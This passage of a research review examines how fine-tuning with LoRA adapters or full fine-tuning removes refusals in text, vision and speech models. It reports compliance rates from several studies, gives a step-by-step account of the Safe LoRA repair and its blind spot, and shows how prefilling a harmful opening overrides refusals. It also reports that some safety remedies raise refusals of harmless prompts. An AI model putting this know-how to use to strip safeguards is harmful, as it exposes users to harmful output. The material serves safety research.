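Adapters on the query and value matrices alone can be enough to remove most refusals from a text model. Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with rank-8 adapters on these matrices, the same rank and placement as SALMONN's. They trained for five epochs on Alpaca, a set of about 50,000 instructions without harmful examples. Afterwards, 86.67% of the model's replies to harmful requests contained no refusal phrase, compared with 3.03% for the original model.

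That figure overstates the harm. On a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful), GPT-4 rated the same replies 2.25 on average, compared with 1.058 for the original model's replies. Many replies without a refusal phrase must therefore have been fairly mild. The earlier figure is still more relevant to refusal drift.

The same rank and placement gave very different results elsewhere in the study. After Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained to summarise 1,000 harmless dialogues, only 9.70% of its replies lacked a refusal phrase. Tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Alpaca at a sensible learning rate raised its share of such replies by only about 3 percentage points. SALMONN's settings therefore aren't enough to predict its refusal loss, even for typed requests, and a backbone with sturdier refusals might lose few of them.

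Xue and Mirzasoleiman compared several adapter placements, again for adding refusals. Adapters on the feed-forward part alone did about as well as adapters on attention and feed-forward together. Adapters on the up matrix alone did as well or better, while those on the gate or down matrix alone did worse. They left comparisons within attention to later work, so their results don't show how an adapter on query and value alone would perform.

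### How Safe LoRA filters an adapter

Hsu and colleagues also developed Safe LoRA, a way to repair an adapter after training without extra data. It treats each adapted matrix separately and needs two versions of the backbone, one from before chat and safety training and one from after.

1. Subtract the weights of the untrained version from those of the safety-trained one. The difference, V = W_aligned − W_unaligned, is the alignment matrix. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the untrained version is the plain Llama-2-7B that Meta also published.
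2. Compute C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped and ‖V‖ is its Frobenius norm. Multiplying by C keeps mainly those directions that alignment changed most. Hsu and colleagues begin with an exact projection formula, but this one is about 250 times faster and worked about as well.
3. Multiply the adapter's correction ΔW by C to get the projected correction, CΔW.
4. Measure the similarity between ΔW and CΔW. This is the cosine of the angle between them, if one treats each matrix as a long list of numbers.
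5. If the similarity is below a chosen threshold, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise, leave it alone. Alternatively, project a fixed number of matrices with the lowest similarity.

The reasoning is that an adapter weakens safety when it moves the weights in directions that differ from those of alignment. Projecting every matrix also tends to remove some of what the adapter learned for the new task, so the threshold limits how many are projected.

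The table shows Llama-2-7B-Chat's results by number of projected matrices. The share of harmful training examples rises from row to row because Hsu and colleagues projected more matrices when the data was more harmful. The model had 64 adapted matrices, two in each of its 32 layers. Hsu and colleagues call each matrix a "layer", so their count of 34 projected "layers" can exceed 32.

| Training data | Matrices projected | Replies without a refusal phrase, plain LoRA | The same, Safe LoRA |
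|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless dialogues to summarise | 7 | 9.70% | 3.94% |
| Dialogues, 10% harmful examples | 7 | 18.18% | 12% |
| Dialogues, 30% harmful examples | 18 | 66.67% | 8.79% |
| Dialogues, 50% harmful examples | 34 | 80.91% | 10.30% |
| 100 harmful examples only | 64 | 95.76% | 3.03% |

On the harmless Alpaca data, Safe LoRA cut the share from 86.67% to 6.67% and slightly improved the model's conversation score. On the dialogues, it barely reduced summary quality. Projecting about 11% of the matrices was the best compromise for Llama-2, and about 35% for Llama-3, whose alignment Hsu and colleagues consider weaker. But the rates vary a good deal between runs. Another experiment with what seems to be the same 10% mixture gave 45.45% for plain LoRA and 8.79% for Safe LoRA.

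A weakness of Safe LoRA is that it checks whether an adapter moves along the line of alignment but doesn't check whether it moves forwards or backwards. For the two rank-1 corrections above, suppose alignment had changed the layer's outputs only along the refusal direction, (0.6, 0.8). The first correction leaves the refusal signal unchanged, but Safe LoRA would delete it because it is perpendicular to that direction and its projection is therefore zero. The second lowers the signal, but Safe LoRA would keep it because it lies entirely along that direction and therefore has a similarity of 1.

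Safe LoRA nevertheless worked in the experiments, perhaps partly because it weakens the adapter. Multiplying by C scales each direction of V by its squared singular value divided by ‖V‖, so a direction that alignment barely changed is almost removed. After training on harmful examples only, with all 64 matrices projected, the model matched the original almost exactly, with the same 3.03% and a conversation score of 6.34 against 6.31. Deleting the adapter would have given the same result. A useful control would delete the adapter from only the seven least similar matrices. If that restored refusals as well as Safe LoRA does, the benefit would come from finding the right matrices, and a developer could switch those off.

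Li and colleagues criticise Safe LoRA because its results depend on settings such as the threshold, and because it needs the pre-alignment backbone, which a developer may not have. Their own method does nearly the opposite of Safe LoRA. It uses about 300 harmful prompts with safe replies to find the directions in which a layer's output is strongest for such exchanges. A fixed matrix then removes those directions from whatever the adapter adds. In the two-number example, where the harmful request's output points along (0.6, 0.8), the matrix would block the second correction and leave the first intact. Li and colleagues say their method beat other LoRA variants on safety, with comparable or better results on the new tasks.

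*RefusalGuard* (2026) is a later defence with a similar aim. In tests on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, plain LoRA training on harmful examples raised the attack success rate to 72–79%, while *RefusalGuard* kept it low. Harmful training data is a much harsher test than speech recordings, so these figures can't be used to predict the effect of ordinary speech training.

If any of these methods were applied to a speech adapter, projection could remove speech skills, because the directions that make a model transcribe well need not lie within those that text alignment changed. Removing SALMONN's adapter made correct transcripts far less probable. Li and colleagues' method may suit speech better because it removes only a few directions, but its harmful prompts should then include spoken ones.

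### Where a vision model lost its refusals

Vision-language models, which join an image encoder to a text backbone, are close relatives of speech models. In *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* (2025), Lee, Kim and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on a standard dataset of images, instructions and answers. They first removed every example that a text safety classifier or an image detector flagged. Training updated the weights of the whole backbone, so the experiment tests full fine-tuning rather than an adapter. The columns give the harmful compliance rate for typed requests and for requests with images, and the rate at which the model refused harmless XSTest prompts.

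| Model | Harmful typed requests | Harmful requests with images | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text backbone | 10.4% | not applicable | 68.0% |
| After training on filtered data | 54.4% | 96.2% | 19.6% |
| The same, with safety examples mixed in | 44.8% | 3.1% | 21.2% |
| The same, with safety examples added afterwards | 0.7% | 0.7% | 73.2% |

Filtering did not prevent the loss of refusals. The drop in the last column shows that the model refused fewer requests of every kind, including harmless ones, while its other text abilities stayed about the same. The speech models that Roh and colleagues tuned on harmless recordings behaved similarly.

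Mixing safety examples made of images with text into the training almost eliminated harmful answers to requests with images but hardly helped with typed requests. Similarly, the effect of SALMONN's text-only stories had failed to carry over from text to audio. Adding the safety examples in a separate stage afterwards fixed the problem for both kinds of request, but the model again refused most harmless XSTest prompts, and its average score on image tests fell from about 64% to 42%.

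Lee and colleagues compared the hidden states of the text backbone and the trained model on the same harmful questions to find where the damage occurred. The states were almost identical in the first layers. Their cosine similarity fell to about 0.5 in layers 6 to 14, which earlier research had identified as important for recognising harmful requests, and to about 0.2 in deeper layers. Each hidden state includes the changes from earlier layers, so low similarity in the deep layers doesn't show that training changed those layers most.

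Freezing layers is a better test. With layers 6 to 14 frozen during training, the harmful compliance rate averaged over typed and image tests was 66.4%, compared with 75.3% without freezing, and image ability did not suffer. The improvement came mostly from typed requests. When Lee and colleagues instead froze layers 15 to 31, almost twice as many, the model still became less safe. They conclude that changes within the safety layers play a key role. The comparison supports this, but a rate of 66.4% means that protecting those layers was far from sufficient.

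A developer could do much the same for a speech model by leaving adapters out of the layers that matter most for refusals. The weights of those layers would not change, but their input still would, because of the connector's vectors and any adapters in earlier layers. The vision result suggests that this would protect refusals of typed requests more than refusals of spoken ones.

The developer would also have to know which layers to skip, and studies disagree. Lee and colleagues' safety layers lie roughly 20% to 45% of the way through a 32-layer model. Xue and Mirzasoleiman added refusals best with adapters in layers 17 to 32 of 48, or about 35% to 65% of the way through, and did worse with early or late layers. Foo and Lee found that the refusal direction in Qwen2.5-Omni had its largest effect around layers 15 to 18 of 28, or about 55% to 65%. The studies used different models and methods,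 so part of the disagreement may reflect real differences between the models. All three ranges are closer to the middle of the network than to its end, but a developer would need to run the test on the particular backbone before deciding where to leave the adapter out.

Lee and colleagues' most successful remedy averaged the weights of two trained models and did not depend on choosing layers. The model with separate safety training had 40% of the weight, and one with extra training on conversations about images had 60%. The averaged model had a harmful compliance rate of about 0.5% and kept an image score of 61.7%. A speech developer could try the same with two adapters trained on the same backbone, one for speech tasks and one for spoken refusals. Averaging the adapters needs no further training, so testing many proportions would take little compute.

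## Training length and learning rate

Rank and placement limit which changes an adapter can make to the backbone, while the learning rate, batch size and number of training steps determine how large those changes become. In text models, a high learning rate and small batches tend to reduce refusals more, but results are mixed on whether longer training does too. For speech models, the nearest thing to a test is a set of nine runs by Roh and colleagues, in which harmful compliance rose steadily with training length in only one of three models.

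### How training carries the weights away

In the simplest kind of training, each step changes the weights by −η · g. Here η is the learning rate and g is the gradient, the direction in which the model's error grows fastest, averaged over the examples in the batch. The number of steps follows from the amount of data:

steps = examples × epochs / batch size

Cutting the batch size from 64 to 8 and changing nothing else gives eight times as many steps per epoch, so the part of the gradient that all examples share moves the weights about eight times as far. Differences between examples also add a random part to each step, which is √8, or about 2.8, times as large with the smaller batch. Because random steps partly cancel, taking eight times as many multiplies the distance by only another 2.8, so the random part also moves the weights about eight times as far in total. In practice both distances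 grow less, because gradients shrink as the model learns the task. Some developers add up the gradients of several batches before taking a step, which has the same effect as a larger batch.

Most developers of language models use optimizers from the Adam family, which rescale the gradient so that each weight moves by at most roughly the learning rate per step. The entries of the adapter's matrix B start at zero, so after 570 steps they can reach about 0.011 at a learning rate of 0.00002 and about 0.11 at 0.0002.

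Moving the weights further doesn't necessarily reduce refusals, since the direction of the change also matters. Springer and colleagues' account implies that a short run with a low learning rate could end before the training path bends towards the refusal directions, whereas Li and colleagues' account implies that the model would start to lose some refusals at the first step.

### The first words of a refusal

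Refusals may be lost early in training because they depend so much on how a reply begins. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7B-Chat 330 harmful requests, and 96.1% of its replies began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When they started the replies of the base Llama-2-7B, which has had no safety training, with "I apologize, but I cannot", its harmful compliance rate fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. When they started the chat model's replies with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it gave a harmful reply 42.1% of the time, compared with almost never otherwise.

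Qi and colleagues conclude that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes this to small gradients after the first few tokens. Even a model without safety training tends to continue a refusal once it has begun, so safety training has little to correct at later positions.

Further training can quickly undo a change this shallow. Qi and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, at a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 64. The harmful compliance rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps and 87.9% after six. The first few tokens had the largest error and therefore the largest gradients. Harmless recordings contain no harmful answers, so training on them should weaken refusals much more slowly.

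To test the idea on harmless data, Qi and colleagues gave each token of a training answer a weight that shrinks as the token becomes more probable than it was in the original model:

weight = 2 / (1 + (p_new / p_original)^β)

They set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second through fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. If training makes a token ten times as probable, its weight falls to about 0.02 at β = 2 but only to 0.89 at β = 0.1. This keeps the first few tokens close to the original model's and lets later ones change freely.

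Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 23.4% of harmful requests after ordinary training on dialogue summaries, and with 3.2% when training protected the first words of its responses. For database queries, the rates were 15.4% and 3.2%. With protection, the model learned both tasks almost as well, but it lost about four points on school mathematics. A Gemma model lost almost no refusals under ordinary training on the same data, so protection could make little difference there. The results show that much of the loss in one text model came from changes to the first words of its responses.

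Speech training might especially disrupt the model's first words because the training answers are often very short. Training normally averages the error over all answer tokens, so the first token gets half the weight in a two-token answer but 0.5% in a 200-token answer. This would help explain why, in Roh and colleagues' experiments, training on short factual answers often raised harmful compliance, while training on answers with written-out reasoning hardly did. Their results for single-letter answers fit this explanation less well, because only Kimi-Audio's harmful compliance rose much.

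In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the plain Qwen2.5-7B and listed the 50 tokens, at any position, that safety training had made most probable in replies to harmful questions, among them "I", "cannot" and "Such". Raising the scores of these tokens in the plain model cut its attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising 50 random tokens left it at 35.0%. Banning the listed tokens increased the rate only to 41.5%. Wang and colleagues say safety depends strongly on these tokens, but the small effect of the ban suggests that the model often avoids a harmful answer without them.

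When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples, its confidence in the listed tokens and its share of safe replies both fell over the epochs. This doesn't prove that one decline caused the other, and the harmful examples make the experiment a harsher test than ordinary speech training.

### Three lengths of training in speech models

Roh and colleagues trained each of their three speech models on a random quarter, half and three quarters of their main training set. The step counts in the table assume that they drew these subsets from all 6,083 recordings and took one step per batch. For Audio Flamingo 3, with three epochs and a batch size of 8, a quarter of the set gives 1,521 × 3 / 8, or about 570 steps. The last two columns give harmful compliance rates on AdvBench and on the second, milder set of harmful questions.

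| Model | Recordings | Steps | AdvBench | Second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0 | 0 | 7.69% | 11.71% |
| | 1,521 | 570 | 13.85% | 19.60% |
| | 3,042 | 1,140 | 18.27% | 21.83% |
| | 4,562 | 1,710 | 24.62% | 24.71% |
| Kimi-Audio | 0 | 0 | 4.62% | 14.16% |
| | 1,521 | 475 | 5.38% | 12.78% |
| | 3,042 | 950 | 2.88% | 12.46% |
| | 4,562 | 1,425 | 32.69% | 25.45% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0 | 0 | 0.19% | 3.41% |
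| | 1,521 | 570 | 5.19% | 19.28% |
| | 3,042 | 1,140 | 12.31% | 22.36% |
| | 4,562 | 1,710 | 10.96% | 21.94% |

Audio Flamingo 3's rate of unsafe responses on AdvBench rose by four to seven points with each extra quarter of the data. Kimi-Audio's rate was lower after 950 steps than before training, then jumped to 32.69%. Qwen2.5-Omni's rate was highest after the middle run. Each model's three trained versions rank in the same order on both test sets, so the choice of test requests probably didn't cause the uneven pattern. The adapters themselves differed, either because of training length or by chance.

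Even a steady rise wouldn't isolate the effect of length, because the longer runs also used more recordings. The longest Audio Flamingo 3 run had three times as many steps and three times as many different questions as the shortest. Training on the same 1,521 recordings for nine epochs instead of three would lengthen the run without adding data. Saving the adapter every 100 steps and testing each copy would take even less compute, and would show whether refusals disappear gradually or all at once.

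The choice of recordings seems to matter more than the number of steps. The highest rate Roh and colleagues measured, 87.12%, came after only about 475 steps of training on recordings chosen for their closeness to harmful requests.

These runs don't isolate the effect of the learning rate either, because each model was trained at only one rate. Kimi-Audio's rate was 0.0002, ten times Audio Flamingo 3's. If Roh and colleagues used an Adam-type optimizer, an entry of B could have moved by up to 0.095 in Kimi-Audio's shortest run and up to 0.034 in Audio Flamingo 3's longest. But harmful compliance was 5.38% after the Kimi-Audio run and 24.62% after the Audio Flamingo 3 run. How far an adapter could have moved is therefore a poor guide to harmful compliance when comparing different models.

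### Optimisation settings in text models

In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025), Kim, Kwak and colleagues varied the training settings while keeping the model the same. They trained all the weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly's roughly 15,000 instructions, with a learning rate of 0.00002 and eight examples on each of two processors. After training, 15.96% of the model's replies to the 520 AdvBench requests contained no refusal phrase. They then tried learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00005, batch sizes from 16 to 256, and gradient accumulation over up to 20 batches per step. They added epochs to the slower runs so that the model still learned the task.

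Lower learning rates, larger batches and more gradient accumulation generally preserved more refusals. The table compares the default settings with the best ones. The last two columns give the success rate on harmless prompts, where higher is better.

| Model | AdvBench replies without a refusal phrase, default | The same, best settings | Harmless prompts, default | Harmless prompts, best settings |
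|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 15.96% | 4.62% | 80.48% | 74.76% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.46% | 13.27% | 88.57% | 80.00% |
| Phi-3-3B | 49.04% | 18.27% | 82.86% | 77.62% |

Kim and colleagues argue that poor training settings, more than harmless data itself, cause much of the loss of refusals. The differences are large enough to take seriously, but all three models also did worse on harmless prompts, so part of the gain may come from a general reluctance to answer. Picking the best of many runs also makes the result look better than it is if rates vary by chance.

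The training data still mattered more than the settings in one of their comparisons. After training on 15,000 instructions from another dataset, ORCA, Llama-2-7B-Chat used a refusal phrase in every reply. After training on 50,000, only 0.19% of its replies lacked one, even though the larger ORCA set takes more than three times as many steps per epoch as Dolly.

Kim and colleagues found that, across their runs, models whose weights had moved further from the original refused less. They also added random noise to the weights, and refusals disappeared at a noise level of 0.004 per weight while general ability declined slowly. But noise of that size on 7 billion weights adds up to a distance of more than 300, whereas the trained models they compared had moved at most about 6. If both are ordinary Euclidean distances, training removes refusals with a far smaller movement than noise does, so the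 direction of the movement matters a great deal.

Kim and colleagues' remedy brought the rate down to 2.70%, but it is hard to see why. After every step, it updates a running average that is 25% its previous value and 75% the new weights. They say that the average preserves what the original model knew, but by their formula, the original weights make up less than a millionth of it after ten steps. If training instead continues from the average each time, the method is roughly equivalent to lowering the learning rate by 25%. Either the method does something that the formula leaves out, or rates vary a lot from run to run.

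Evidence conflicts on how the number of epochs affects refusals. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca for one epoch at a learning rate of 0.00002 and a batch size of 128. In about 390 steps, the rate of harmful replies rose from 0.3% to 16.1%. Smaller batches with a higher learning rate generally raised this rate more, but extra epochs did not necessarily raise it further. The paper suggests this is because an overfitted model also gets worse at answering harmful requests.

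Kim and colleagues found that the effect of training for more epochs depended on the learning rate. At 0.00005, Llama-2-7B-Chat lost refusals early and stayed unsafe. At 0.00002, the share of replies without a refusal phrase fell from 15.56% to 8.56%, apparently as they added epochs.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, saw a rise in every case. They trained three chat models on mathematics problems or database queries for up to 20 epochs and measured the harmful compliance rate on the way:

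| Model | Training data | 0 epochs | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 1.5% | 7.6% | 9.4% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Database queries | 1.5% | 28.5% | 36.4% | 45.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Mathematics | 23.6% | 29.4% | 34.5% | 42.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Database queries | 23.6% | 34.5% | 41.3% | 62.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 12.1% | 14.5% | 19.3% | 31.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Database queries | 12.1% | 27.0% | 39.4% | 52.8% |

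Each row repeats the same data, unlike the speech runs, so new examples can't explain the rise. Zhang and colleagues argue that gradients for the new task often point partly against those that preserve safety, so training gradually pushes the model away from refusing. The Qwen2.5-7B rows are the most relevant to speech, because Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni both use that model as their backbone.

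The three studies used different data, learning rates and scoring, and any of these could explain the disagreement. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports the same conflict in earlier work and notes that researchers usually run such experiments once, with fixed settings. A moderate learning rate has better support than stopping early, because the 2023 study and Kim and colleagues agree on it.

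### From thousands of recordings to millions

Audio Flamingo 3's longest random run used 4,562 recordings three times each, or about 13,700 examples. SALMONN's instruction tuning had 2.3 million examples, about 170 times as many. A single pass through SALMONN's examples at a batch size of 8 would take about 290,000 steps.

A straight line through Audio Flamingo 3's results rises about 5.6 points per 570 steps and reaches 100% after about 9,300 steps, roughly 3% of the way through SALMONN's data. The actual curve must bend before then, but three data points are too few to show where. The text models don't share a standard curve that could be used instead. In Zhang and colleagues' mathematics runs, the rise slowed after the first five epochs for Llama-3.1-8B but sped up for Qwen2.5-7B.

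The type of training also differs, because SALMONN learned mainly to transcribe. As it became more likely to transcribe, its harmful compliance rate might rise during the first few thousand steps and then fall, while refusals kept disappearing. In that case, a line fitted to the early steps would mispredict both harmful compliance and refusals.

The number of training steps is also a poor guide to how much a stage changes behaviour. SALMONN had been transcribing spoken questions, and twelve final steps of training on stories about audio were enough to make it answer them. Phi-4-Multimodal had far more speech training than any of the models Roh and colleagues trained and still rarely gave harmful replies, but its training included spoken safety examples.

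## Full fine-tuning of the backbone, as in Qwen-Audio

Instead of adding an adapter, a developer can train every weight of the backbone, as Alibaba did for its speech model Qwen-Audio-Chat. The model might lose more refusals this way than with LoRA, because nothing limits the rank of the change. Qwen-Audio-Chat can't be used to check this, because its backbone had no instruction tuning before the speech stage and probably had few refusals to lose. Other released speech models differ in too many ways for a useful comparison. A fair test would train one backbone both ways and compare refusals once both versions had learned the speech tasks equally well.

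### Which weights Alibaba trained

In *Qwen-Audio*, Chu, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained different weights in the pre-training and chat stages. For pre-training, they joined an audio encoder with 640 million parameters, initialized from Whisper, to Qwen-7B, a text model with 7.7 billion. They froze Qwen-7B and trained only the encoder, for 500,000 steps of 120 examples each. The data covered more than 30 tasks and included 30,000 hours of transcribed speech and 25,000 hours of captioned music. Tags before each answer specified the task, the language, and whether to add timestamps.

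This stage produces Qwen-Audio, whose backbone still has the weights of Qwen-7B and so treats typed text exactly as Qwen-7B does. It transcribes slightly better than SALMONN, with word error rates of 2.0% and 4.2% on the two LibriSpeech test sets against SALMONN's 2.1% and 4.9%. Alibaba therefore didn't need to change the backbone to get good transcription, but did so to get a model that could hold a conversation.

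In the chat stage, Chu and colleagues froze the encoder and trained all the weights of Qwen-7B on 20,000 examples. People wrote demonstrations for each task, GPT-3.5 generated more questions and answers from the text labels, and a set of dialogues about audio added reasoning and story writing. Some examples were pure text, so that the model could handle conversations with and without sound, but Chu and colleagues don't give the proportion. They mention no refusals or other safety data.

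The stage ran for 8,000 steps with a batch size of 128. If each step used one such batch, the model saw every example about 51 times (8,000 × 128 / 20,000). The learning rate peaked at 0.00001, a twentieth of the rate that Roh and colleagues used for their Kimi-Audio adapter. The instruction stages of SALMONN and Qwen-Audio-Chat were therefore very different kinds of training:

| | SALMONN | Qwen-Audio-Chat |
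|---|---|---|
| Backbone at the start | Vicuna-13B, a chat model | Qwen-7B, without instruction tuning |
| Backbone weights in training | An adapter of about 6.6 million | All 7.7 billion |
| Instruction examples | About 2.3 million | 20,000 |
| Trained backbone weights per example | About 3 | 385,000 |

Qwen-Audio-Chat had 385,000 adjustable weights per example and was trained on each example dozens of times, so it could memorise much of its training set. SALMONN's adapter had far less capacity to do so. Any difference in how the two models refuse could come from the amount and repetition of data as easily as from the choice between an adapter and full fine-tuning.

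### Preference training in Qwen2-Audio

Alibaba's next model, Qwen2-Audio, kept Qwen-7B as its backbone and added a third training stage. *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report* (Chu, Xu et al., 2024) describes pre-training on a larger dataset with ordinary written prompts in place of the tags, then instruction tuning on a carefully selected dataset, then direct preference optimization (DPO). Qwen2-Audio was trained to take both spoken and written commands, whereas SALMONN was trained only on written ones. A spoken harmful request is therefore much closer to what Qwen2-Audio learned to treat as a request.

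DPO uses an input x, which here includes audio, together with a reply that human annotators marked as good and another that they marked as bad. The loss for one such example is

loss = −log σ( β · log[P(good)/P_ref(good)] − β · log[P(bad)/P_ref(bad)] )

P is the probability that the model in training gives a reply, and P_ref is the probability under a frozen copy made before this stage. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the model responds to a change in the probabilities. At the start, P equals P_ref, so both logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, about 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the good reply and halves that of the bad one, the bracket becomes log 2 − log 0.5 = log 4, σ gives 0.8, and the loss falls to about 0.22.

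The preference pairs determine whether this stage strengthens or weakens refusals. DPO makes refusals more likely if the preferred reply to a harmful recording is a refusal, and less likely if the annotators mostly preferred full answers to cautious ones. Chu and colleagues say that DPO improved factuality and "adherence to desired behavior", but they don't say whether any of the pairs involved harmful requests.

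The Qwen2-Audio Technical Report also doesn't state in its text which weights Alibaba froze at each stage. Its training formula lists the parameters of both the backbone and the encoder as trainable, but the 2023 Qwen-Audio paper has the same formula, and there Alibaba froze one of the two in each stage. By analogy with Qwen-Audio-Chat, Alibaba most likely fine-tuned the full backbone in Qwen2-Audio's later stages, but this is an assumption.

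### A backbone with few refusals to lose

Refusals usually come from instruction tuning and preference training, and Qwen-7B had neither. According to *Speech-IFEval*, the Qwen-Audio models learned to follow instructions during speech training. SALMONN's backbone, by contrast, could already follow instructions before speech training, so the test can measure how much of that ability it lost.

A plain pre-trained model still refuses some requests. In tests by Wang, Shi and colleagues, the plain Qwen2.5-7B had an attack success rate of only 33.5%. But a model that fails to give a harmful answer may have gone off topic rather than refused, and nothing in Qwen-7B's training rewarded it for refusing.

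Qwen-7B-Chat, which Yang and colleagues tested on typed harmful questions, is a poor substitute for the missing starting point. Alibaba made it by training Qwen-7B on text conversations, and the speech models also started from Qwen-7B. Comparing Qwen-7B-Chat with Qwen2-Audio shows the results of two ways of training the same model, but not what speech training removed, because the speech models never had Qwen-7B-Chat's training.

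Yang and colleagues found that most of Qwen2-Audio's safe replies to harmful spoken questions are explicit refusals. Since Qwen-7B had learned little about refusing, most of that behaviour probably came from Alibaba's instruction tuning or DPO with audio. If so, Qwen2-Audio gained refusals during speech training, the opposite of refusal drift.

### Instruction following in the three models

*Speech-IFEval* reports an instruction-following rate for the Qwen-Audio models but no forgetting rate, because there is no instruction-tuned backbone to compare them with. The table lists the instruction-following rate alongside accuracy on four speech tasks with plain instructions.

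| Measure | SALMONN | Qwen-Audio-Chat | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following rate | 36.89% | 32.98% | 47.11% |
| Word error rate (lower is better) | 2.64% | 2.49% | 2.73% |
| Gender recognition | 72.5% | 75.0% | 89.0% |
| Emotion recognition | 33.0% | 37.0% | 67.5% |
| General questions about speech | 32.13% | 30.03% | 44.44% |

The top row does not rank LoRA against full fine-tuning, even though LoRA's rate is slightly above that of the 2023 version of full fine-tuning and below that of the 2024 version. SALMONN's 36.89% is what remained of the 74.07% that Vicuna-13B scored on the same instructions, while the two Qwen rates are what a model without instruction tuning gained.

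Whether Qwen-Audio-Chat lost ability depends on Qwen-7B's own score, which is missing. If Qwen-7B would have scored 25%, Qwen-Audio-Chat improved by about a third. If it would have scored 60%, Qwen-Audio-Chat lost 45% of its ability, nearly as much as SALMONN. Using Qwen-7B-Chat's score of 73.34% would give a loss of 55%, but that would include ability the backbone never had.

The speech model BLSP-emo had a better starting point, Qwen-7B-Chat, and was trained to reproduce that text model's own responses. It scored 60.20%, well above both Alibaba models, and lost about 18% relative to its backbone. It kept the ability to follow instructions but was poor at transcription, with a word error rate of 56.14%.

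Full fine-tuning also doesn't prevent the sort of rigidity that Tang and colleagues blamed on SALMONN's adapter. When *Speech-IFEval* added a format requirement to the instruction to transcribe, Qwen-Audio-Chat's word error rate rose from 2.49% to 26.25%, while SALMONN's rose from 2.64% to 18.48%. When asked, Qwen2-Audio put its answers in capital letters 76.8% of the time but never produced valid JSON.

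### Plain harmful requests, typed and spoken

*JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) directly measures harmful answers from both SALMONN-13B and Qwen2-Audio. The benchmark mainly tests attacks on speech models, but it also includes 246 harmful requests without any attack, taken from four existing lists, including AdvBench, with duplicates removed. Google's text-to-speech service read the requests aloud. GPT-4o rated each reply from 1 (safest) to 5, and a rating of 4 or 5 counted as a harmful answer.

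Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 17 of 246 typed requests (6.9%) and 18 of 246 spoken ones (7.3%), which is essentially no difference. SALMONN-13B gave harmful answers to 38.6% of the same spoken requests, more than five times as many.

Peng and colleagues also had other voices read the plain requests. Six people recorded some of them.

| Voice | SALMONN-13B | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Default synthetic voice, US accent | 38.6% | 7.3% |
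| Synthetic male voice | 39.0% | 15.4% |
| Synthetic female voice | 38.2% | 15.4% |
| British accent | 19.1% | 8.9% |
| Indian accent | 35.8% | 11.0% |
| Australian accent | 34.6% | 11.4% |
| Human recordings | 33.5% | 7.2% |

They conclude that the voice hardly matters on average over twelve models, but it sometimes did for these two. Qwen2-Audio's rate doubled when a clearly male or female voice replaced the default one, and SALMONN's halved with a British accent. A gap of 8 points between two speech models, measured with one voice, could therefore shrink or disappear with another. The gap between SALMONN and Qwen2-Audio is large enough to remain in all seven rows.

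Scoring and choice of requests matter even more. Feng and colleagues found that the same SALMONN-13B gave harmful answers to 73.55% of spoken AdvBench requests, nearly twice the *JALMBench* rate. Their requests were spoken in emotional tones, and the two groups gave the judge model different instructions.

A model can also have a low rate of harmful answers even if it seldom refuses. Peng and colleagues noticed that SALMONN often replies with just a few words of agreement, such as "Sure" or "Yes, I can help you". These replies aren't refusals, but they normally wouldn't count as harmful either. SALMONN therefore probably refuses less often than its 38.6% rate of harmful answers suggests.

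This doesn't show that full fine-tuning protects refusals better than LoRA. Vicuna already answered many harmful typed questions before SALMONN's developers trained it, and they added no preference training, while Alibaba did. Freeze-Omni, whose builders didn't change the backbone at all, gave harmful answers to 13.0% of the spoken requests, compared with 7.3% for Qwen2-Audio. If the amount of change to the backbone determined how often a model gave harmful answers, Freeze-Omni should have given fewer.

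To look for an explanation, Peng and colleagues plotted the hidden states of the last layer of Qwen2-Audio's backbone. Harmless and harmful requests stayed clearly apart when spoken, as they did when typed. In LLaMA-Omni, another speech model, all spoken requests fell into a single cluster, and the rate of harmful answers rose from 9.6% for typed requests to 58.9% for spoken ones. Peng and colleagues suggest that refinements such as training on text and audio together can close this gap. Alibaba's DPO stage, which used inputs with audio, may have done this for Qwen2-Audio, but Peng and colleagues didn't test the model without it.

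### LoRA and full fine-tuning in text models

Text models allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can train the same chat model with adapters and with full fine-tuning. The 2023 study *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* drew attention to the loss of refusals after harmless tuning, and researchers have since seen it with both methods. Hsu and colleagues' LoRA runs and Kim and colleagues' full fine-tuning runs both started from Llama-2-7B-Chat. With LoRA, the share of replies without a refusal phrase was 9.70% or 86.67%, depending on the harmless data, and with full fine-tuning it was 0% or 15.96%. These figures don't show which method is worse, because the answer changes with the runs compared and the two groups used different learning rates, numbers of epochs and test requests.

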